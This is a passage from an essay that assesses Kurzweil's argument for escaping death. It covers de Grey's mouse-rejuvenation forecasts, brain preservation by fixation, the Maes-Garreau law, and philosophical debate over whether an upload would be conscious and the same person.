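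De Grey (2007), in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, explains why later rounds of treatment are harder. The first treatment, at 60, removes 60 years of easy-to-repair damage and leaves 60 years of difficult damage. When the patient returns at 80, biologically 60 again, they have 20 years of easy damage and 80 of difficult damage. The same treatment might now take off ten years instead of twenty, and even less the next time. To stay ahead, researchers would have to halve the damage they cannot repair about every 40 years at first, and less often after that.

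That requirement is much easier to meet than 10 per cent a year, but it applies only after the first treatments work. De Grey supports it with the history of flight, in which people failed for centuries and then went from the Wright brothers to Concorde in under seventy years. But today's airliners are slower than Concorde was, so the example also shows that a breakthrough can start a long run of improvements without guaranteeing that they continue.

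De Grey also named the result that would show repair was possible: "robust mouse rejuvenation", which meant taking mice of a long-lived strain at two-thirds of their normal lifespan and trebling the time they had left. In 2004 he gave this a high probability within ten years if funding reached perhaps $100 million a year. Established researchers in the field were unimpressed. MIT Technology Review's *Be Sane about Antiaging Science* (2005) called his claims about human lifespans absurd. The magazine then helped to offer $20,000 to anyone who could show that his programme was unworthy of learned debate. In 2006 the judges decided that nobody had done so, but also that de Grey had not shown the programme would work.

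The mice he forecast did not appear within ten years. His programme never received anything close to the $100 million a year that the forecast assumed, so the forecast was not tested under those conditions, but he had also used 2016 as the date in his worked example.

The first large attempt ran from early 2023 to early 2025, according to LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, de Grey writes that his foundation gave 1,000 mice, aged 18 months and with about a year left to live, up to four treatments: the drug rapamycin, a drug to clear worn-out "senescent" cells, gene therapy to lengthen the ends of their chromosomes, and transplants of bone marrow stem cells. The goal was to add 12 months to their lives.

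Live Forever Club reports in *Rejuvenating aging how LEVF aims to treat the root cause of disease* that the treatments' effects added up, but that four treatments were not enough. More of the mice lived to a good age, but the longest-lived ones did not set new records. Yabluchanskiy (2026) notes in *In footsteps of robust mouse* that de Grey called the senescent-cell drug "a bust". The foundation blames infrequent dosing and plans a second study with 2,000 mice, eight treatments and repeated doses.

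The target has also become easier. Fight Aging!'s *Treatment of Aging Will Require Combined Therapies, But Haphazard Combination Doesn't Work* reprints the foundation's current definition of robust mouse rejuvenation, which is adding at least 12 months to both average and maximum lifespan. For a mouse with a year left, this means doubling its remaining life, whereas the 2004 definition required tripling it. Twenty-two years after the forecast, nobody has met even the easier target.

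Other combinations have done better when started earlier in life. In 2025 a Max Planck team reported that rapamycin together with trametinib, a cancer drug, lengthened the lives of mice by about 30 per cent when treatment began in young adulthood. A person of 70, however, needs a treatment that works when started late in life.

In people, the most ambitious work is still confined to single organs. In early 2026, American regulators cleared the first human trial of cellular reprogramming, which uses genes to return old cells to a younger state, according to the Lifespan Research Institute's *Rejuvenation Roundup February 2026* (2026). The trial will treat two eye diseases, so success would be important for patients going blind, but we would learn very little from it about how long they will live.

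### Preserving the brain instead

Someone who expects to die before uploading arrives can have their brain preserved. Kurzweil has said that dying before 2029 "would be a setback", but that future machines could still scan his frozen body. Preservation changes the fifth premise completely, because a brain in storage doesn't age. An upload in 2125 would be as good as one in 2045 if the brain still held the person's memories and somebody had looked after it.

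Ordinary freezing forms ice crystals that tear cells apart. Cryonics companies therefore replace much of the brain's water with antifreeze and cool the brain into a glass-like solid without ice. The antifreeze enters brain tissue slowly and draws water out, so the brain shrinks, and the shrunken tissue is hard to trace under an electron microscope.

In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published a method that fixes the brain before cooling it. They pump glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels, and within minutes it ties neighbouring proteins together and stops decay. A detergent then opens the blood-brain barrier so that the antifreeze can enter gradually without shrinking the tissue. They then cool the brain to about −135 °C, where chemical change practically stops. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded the method its small-mammal prize in 2016 for a rabbit brain and its large-mammal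 prize in 2018 for a pig brain. Electron microscope images of both brains showed neurons and synapses in good condition.

Glutaraldehyde also kills every cell, and no known treatment could revive the tissue, so the method makes sense only for someone who hopes to be scanned. McIntyre's company, Nectome, said so in 2018, when it proposed to preserve terminally ill people at the moment of death. After the publicity, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its research link with the company.

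The prize-winning experiment pumped the chemicals into living pigs under anaesthetic, which doctors cannot lawfully do to a person. In 2026 Nectome reported a version, tested on pigs, that would fit physician-assisted death, which is legal in several American states. The team waited until the heart had stopped, then opened the chest, washed out the blood and pumped in the fixative. It reported that the brain's fine structure survived well if the procedure began within about 15 minutes. After a longer delay, small vessels clog and the fixative misses parts of the brain.

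This is a useful advance, and it also shows who could benefit. A person who dies at home in the night has usually been dead for hours before anyone arrives. To be well preserved, someone would have to choose when and where to die, probably while they still had good months left. The choice is worst for people with dementia, because the disease destroys what the procedure is meant to save.

Nobody has yet read a memory from a preserved brain, even a mouse's. The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey put the chance that this is possible in theory at 41 per cent, even assuming a perfect procedure. Microscopists check a preserved brain by looking at samples far smaller than a grain of rice, so they cannot rule out damage elsewhere. Fixation holds proteins in place but lets many small molecules wash away, and an emulation might need some of them.

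A preserved brain also needs to be stored safely until uploading is possible. If a storage company has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its brains through bankruptcy, fire or neglect, the chance of a brain surviving until 2045 is about 83 per cent, and until 2125 about 37 per cent. Most of the people frozen in the first years of cryonics, in the 1960s and early 1970s, thawed when relatives or small companies ran out of money. Today's organisations set aside funds for long-term care, so they should do better, but none has yet operated for a century.

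### Dates that fall within the forecaster's lifetime

Critics have long suspected that people who hope to escape death predict that the technology will arrive in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a talk about colleagues who wanted to upload their minds. She had collected their forecasts of when this would be possible and found that the dates tended to fall around the forecaster's seventieth birthday. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar, and in 2007 Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law. In Kelly's version, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at about the latest date that would still let them enjoy it.

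Kurzweil's forecast for longevity escape velocity fits the law. He turned 60 in February 2008, and by the present life table, a man of 60 can expect to live another 21.79 years, which in his case means until the end of 2029. That is almost exactly the date he long gave. His forecast for the singularity does not fit, because he has kept to 2045 for more than twenty years and would be 97 by then, well past a normal lifespan. De Grey, who was about 41 in 2004, thought effective human treatments were 25 to 100 years away, a range that extends far beyond his own natural life.

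Two studies have tested the law on forecasts of human-level AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 dated predictions and, where they could find the forecaster's age, compared the predicted date with that person's life expectancy. The dates did not cluster around the end of the forecasters' expected lives. The law also implies that older forecasters should expect AI sooner, but AI Impacts found practically no link between age and the predicted wait. Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

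These results are evidence against the law as a general rule about forecasters. They are weaker evidence about uploading, because most people who predict AI do not expect it to save their lives. Maes's informal collection is still the main evidence on forecasts in which the forecaster's own survival is at stake.

Kurzweil has said that his father's death from a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22, first led him to think about defeating death. That motive explains why he went looking for an argument, but the argument can still be sound. A person with a fatal disease may badly want a cure and be right that one is coming. Sceptics have motives too. De Grey says that senior gerontologists avoid the subject because they fear for their reputations, and Olshansky has been defending the same prediction since 1990.

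Kurzweil's date of 2032 for longevity escape velocity rests on his judgement that simulated trials will arrive and work. No calculation supports it comparable to his formula for the price of computing, which anyone can test without considering what he hoped for. His motives therefore matter more when assessing the date, and a reader may reasonably ask what he wants to be true and give the date less weight as a result.

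## Whether an upload would be conscious and the same person

Even if an emulation recalled every fact the volunteer had sealed in an envelope, people could still disagree about whether the volunteer had survived and whether the emulation was conscious. Better scans and faster computers would not settle either question. Measurements can at least support or weaken the other five premises, but not the sixth, that the upload is the same person as the original.

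### Kurzweil's puzzle

Kurzweil himself recognized the difficulty of saying whether an upload would be the same person. In his 2001 essay, he starts from the fact that the atoms in a body keep changing. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every moment, but the pattern can last for years. On this view, a person is a pattern of matter and energy.

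In Kurzweil's view, a copy would not have to match the pattern perfectly. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that nobody can copy a brain's quantum states exactly. Kurzweil replied that his own quantum state had changed in the past minute, so a copy that differed from him by no more than that would be good enough for any purpose.

He then raises a case against his own view. Someone scans him while he sleeps, builds a new Ray in a computer, and tells him in the morning that they no longer need his old brain. He might wish the new Ray well, but he would not agree to die, because he is still here and might never have known about the copy. So the copy is not him, even though it has his pattern.

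Gradual replacement seems safer, but Kurzweil leaves open whether the person would survive it. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a few of Ray's neurons with artificial ones that do the same job, and Ray and his friends agree that he is the same man. The surgeons continue region by region until nothing biological is left. Kurzweil points out that copying Ray and then destroying the original would have the same result, an artificial Ray and no biological one. If that kills him, gradual replacement should kill him too. And since his body is always replacing its own atoms, perhaps he is already constantly being replaced by someone very like him. Kurzweil repeated the argument in an essay reprinted in 2020 and again left the question open.

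Two processes with the same result may differ in ways that matter, but the puzzle depends on treating them as equivalent. Most people would call a ship the same ship after a crew had replaced its planks one by one over many years, but they would not say that of a replica built in another yard, even if somebody burned the original.

Kurzweil also exaggerates how fast the brain replaces itself when he says that even neurons change their molecules within weeks. Most neurons last a lifetime and largely keep their original DNA, so the brain retains more of its material than a pattern in a stream does.

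### Replacing a brain one part at a time

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) divides the question of survival into whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the same person. He considers three methods. Destructive uploading slices and scans the brain, then builds the emulation. Non-destructive uploading scans the brain and leaves it working. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, and this repeats until every neuron has been replaced.

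A system is conscious, in Chalmers's sense, if there is something it is like to be that system. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Biological theorists think it requires living tissue. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either.

His main argument uses gradual uploading. If every artificial part responds to every input exactly as the original part would have, the person's behaviour stays the same throughout, including what they say about their own experience.

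If consciousness disappeared suddenly, it would disappear at one particular replacement. Engineers could divide that replacement into smaller and smaller steps, until replacing a single neuron, or part of one, made the difference between a full mental life and none. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. If consciousness faded instead, someone halfway through might see only in black and white while describing a sunset in detail and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

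People can be badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, patients whose visual cortex no longer works insist that they can see. But they also bump into furniture and describe things that aren't there, because their brains are damaged. In Chalmers's case everything works normally, so the error would have no such cause. The argument is good if the replacement parts are perfect, but that is a large assumption.

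### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Kurzweil's 1999 book for The New York Review of Books, denied that running a program could be enough to produce a mind. In his best-known argument, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written. He understands none of it, and Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules would understand nothing either.

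One reply is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. He also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to what an upload would be. He said that if the man opened and closed valves on water pipes arranged like those neurons, there would still be no understanding anywhere. He argued that the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing but lack the brain's power to cause a mind, just as a computer simulation of a fire does not burn anything.

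According to excerpts that Amara Angelica posted to a mailing list in 2001, Kurzweil replied that the argument would also prove that brains understand nothing, since no single neuron knows any Chinese. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, blamed the dispute on old philosophical intuitions that conflict with the newer sciences of mind.

The scale of the example does make it hard to trust those intuitions about what the system would or would not understand. At 1.4 × 10^19 operations for each second of brain activity, a man doing one operation a second would need about 440 billion years to work through one second of a Chinese speaker's thought, which is more than thirty times the age of the universe.

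Chalmers accepts that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but he points out that a simulated computer is a real computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts are organised. If consciousness also depends only on organisation, a good enough simulation will be conscious. Searle thinks consciousness is more like wetness and requires a special causal power of the brain, but he never identified that power. Chalmers's evidence that no such power exists is the gradual-replacement argument, so the dispute depends on whether that argument works.

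### Cells are not planks

Scientists describe the brain as a network that passes signals. In *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that believers in uploading mistake this useful model for the mind itself.

In his view, replacing neurons is nothing like replacing a ship's planks. A plank has a fixed shape and one function, and the crew can change it in dry dock. A neuron grows, responds to hormones and to neighbouring cells that are not neurons, and behaves differently depending on its history. Because it has no fixed list of functions, nobody could know that an artificial part did everything the neuron would have done. The surgeons would also have to make each swap while the brain was working.

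Jaeger thinks this problem is one of principle. A living cell makes itself through processes that all depend on one another. Its enzymes link amino acids into chains, the chains fold into working proteins only under the right conditions inside the cell, and proteins in the cell's membrane maintain those conditions. But a computer's hardware comes from a factory, and its software cannot rebuild it. Drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, Jaeger concludes that no program can capture everything a living thing might do. He describes Rosen's result both as a proof and as a conjecture, and admits that it is controversial. In an interview with Matthew Sheffield, *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, he adds that an organism works to stay alive even in a coma, whereas people can save a program to a disk and restart it later.

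Other critics object that uploading leaves out the rest of the body. De Gruyter's *Can We Cheat Death via Mind-Uploading?* compares uploading to Plato's picture of a soul trapped in flesh and prefers Aristotle's view that mental life is an expression of being a particular kind of organism. A supporter of uploading can partly answer this objection by giving the emulation a body, as Kurzweil always intended. He thought a mind without one would soon become depressed.

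Jaeger's point about the list of jobs is strong, and the history of the worm models supports it. But it mostly shows that perfect replacement parts may be impossible, while Chalmers's claim was about what would follow if engineers had them. Brains also keep working despite losing neurons throughout life. Experiments would have to determine how accurate the parts must be.

The argument from self-making needs another step, because something could be essential to life without being essential to consciousness. Experimenters can block most protein production in an animal's brain for an hour or more. The animal stays awake and can still learn, though it later forgets what it learned. This suggests that experience does not depend from moment to moment on cells building their own parts. Jaeger could correctly answer that the cells are still alive and maintaining themselves in other ways.

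He challenges his opponents to carry out the swaps. A patient who slurred words or lost memories would show him to be right about the neurons, but he could still call the result a simulation if the patient reported feeling fine. Kurzweil concedes that no objective test for consciousness exists, but he expects people to accept machines' claims to be conscious because the machines will be so convincing. He calls this a political prediction.

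### BioDave and DigiDave

Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of him would have the same kind of experiences as he does, but if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would still be dead. So having the same organisation as a person is not enough to be that person, even if it is enough to be conscious.

The pessimistic argument starts with a non-destructive upload of a man called Dave, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave keeps the house and the friends, and the natural explanation is that he is Dave and DigiDave is not. If the scan had destroyed the original brain, DigiDave would be just the same, so it is hard to see how the destruction could turn him into Dave. Some philosophers accept that it does, because they think a person survives as whichever later being most closely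 continues them. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to another body.

The optimistic argument starts with surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. No single step seems able to kill him, so the fully artificial man at the end is still Dave. The surgeons could also finish in hours, minutes or seconds, and no particular speed seems fatal. At the limit they replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading, so by this argument Dave would survive that too. The weakness is that arguments built from tiny steps can also lead to the false conclusion that one grain of sand is a heap. A pessimist can reply that a person survives gradual replacement because of the intermediate stages, which instant replacement lacks.

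Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is fairly confident about gradual uploading, especially if the person stays conscious throughout. But current technology is closer to the destructive method. Every complete brain map so far has come from slicing a dead brain, while gradual uploading would need billions of devices that can work inside a living one. People who have their brains preserved could not be uploaded gradually unless someone first revived the brain.

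Someone may not need an unbroken stream of consciousness to remain the same person. Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* argues that requiring one conflicts with how doctors and society treat patients. For some heart operations, for example, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and nobody thinks a different person wakes up afterwards. But the patient wakes with the same brain, so the example doesn't show that a person could survive without it.

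### Parfit's answer

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people are wrong to worry about whether a future person will be them. Suppose surgeons could transplant half of someone's brain into a new body, and that half were enough to preserve memories and character. If the other half were destroyed, most people would say the patient had survived. Now suppose the surgeons transplant each half into a different body. Two different people wake up, so the patient can't be both, and nothing favours one over the other. Strictly, the patient is neither. But each transplant has worked as well as the single one did, so the result can hardly be as bad for the patient as death.

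Parfit concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of connections such as remembering a day or carrying out an earlier plan, and continuity is an overlapping chain of them. Chalmers extends this idea to uploading, which Parfit did not discuss. On this view, if DigiDave is conscious and has the right connections to Dave, DigiDave preserves what matters in Dave's survival, whether or not BioDave is still alive.

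Parfit's view makes uploading worth more than a pessimist thinks, but it also lowers the value of living for a very long time, because psychological connections weaken over the years. An upload would be about as closely connected to the person scanned as anyone is to themselves the next morning, but after a thousand years it might remember almost nothing of that person's life. On the same view, a mind enlarged as much as Kurzweil expects by 2045 might also keep little of what mattered to the person who began the process, even if the process never copied or destroyed anything.

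Parfit's view is hardest to accept for the person being copied. In one of his examples, a machine makes a replica on Mars of a man on Earth, but damages the original man's heart, leaving him a few days to live. Parfit thought the man's prospect was about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in that position would probably still be terrified, and Parfit would say that their fear was mistaken.

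### Objections to survival by copying

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks the pattern view fails. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space. In an upload, a machine measures the brain and sends the data elsewhere, but no part of the brain travels with it. The data could also be sent to two computers. If having the pattern were enough, both uploads would be the original person and therefore the same person as each other, which they are not. A supporter of the pattern view could add that a person must follow a continuous path, but an upload would not meet that requirement.

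She also rejects the idea that the mind is software, because a program is abstract, like an equation, while a mind exists at a place and time and makes things happen. Jonah Goldwater similarly argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading a mind would be possible only if minds were abstract objects, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies.

*Mental Transference (Mind up-loading)* (2021) argues for animalism, the view that each of us is a particular living organism. On this view, an upload cannot be the same individual because it breaks the organism's continuity. Brain transplants are a problem for animalism, though. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would say you went with the brain, although the organism stayed behind.

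Parfit's followers can accept nearly everything Schneider and Goldwater say about identity and still deny that identity matters. Mark Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) takes a middle position. Walker argues that uploading loses the particular individual but saves the type, as a new printing saves a novel, and that this may be worth the loss. It may not reassure the individual who is about to be destroyed.

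### What philosophers think

In late 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. They asked the same about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. Of the 7,685 philosophers they invited, 1,785 completed the survey, and about 1,000 answered the question on uploading (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*).

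| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter rebuilds the person | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

The teletransporter produces a living human body, so it raises the question of identity without the question of whether a computer can be conscious. The share of philosophers who answer "death" is 14 percentage points higher for uploading than for the teletransporter. Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain much of the difference, but even for the teletransporter, more philosophers answer "death" than "survival".

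A psychological view of personal identity, the view most favourable to uploading, was favoured by 43.7 per cent of respondents. Even if everyone who regarded uploading as survival belonged to this group, more than a third of the group did not regard it that way. 67.1 per cent said that Searle's Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but 39.2 per cent accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8 per cent rejected this.

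The optional questions may have attracted enthusiasts, but the results on uploading were nearly the same among people who had to answer that question. A bigger weakness is that the question doesn't distinguish gradual from sudden replacement, and Chalmers's own confidence depends heavily on that difference. Bourget and Chalmers also doubt that a majority of philosophers is much of a guide to the truth, so the percentages are not probabilities of surviving.

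### Deciding without knowing

Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that uploading is irrational because there will always be some risk that it kills the person, so nobody needs to settle the metaphysics to decide against it. Neil Levy's *Searle's Wager* replies that a rule against anything that might mean death would forbid far too much.

Whether a person should accept a destructive upload depends on how many years of life they would give up. Suppose they put the chance of surviving the upload at 25 per cent and value every year of life equally. If they had one year left to live, they should accept if the upload would run for more than four years, but if they had fifty years left, it would have to run for more than 200. If medicine had reached longevity escape velocity, a healthy person would be risking centuries. Agar's argument therefore gets stronger as the rest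 of Kurzweil's programme succeeds.

### If the sixth premise is false

The premise can fail in two ways, and they leave different parts of the argument standing.

| Conclusion | Uploads are conscious but new people | Uploads are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Technology accelerates and AI speeds up research | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Emulations help scientists study the brain | Yes, but the subjects are people | Yes |
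| Someone with the original's memories enjoys life | Yes | No |
| The person scanned escapes death | No | No |

If uploads are conscious but new people, the singularity could still create a great many minds that remember human lives and are glad to exist. Each would feel that it had walked into a scanner and woken up in a machine. For the people scanned, uploading would be closer to having children than to living on, although Parfit would say they had lost little. Medicine that keeps the original body alive would matter much more, since it would be the only way to live longer. A patient who chose an early death to have their brain well preserved would be giving up their last good months for somebody else's benefit.

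If uploads are not conscious, acceleration could continue and machines could still become far more capable than people, because both depend on what machines do, not what they feel. But the person scanned would lose even Parfit's consolation, because there would be nobody for them to be connected to. Gradual replacement, which Chalmers considers the safest method, would become the most deceptive, because patients would keep telling their families that they felt fine, and more people would sign up as a result.
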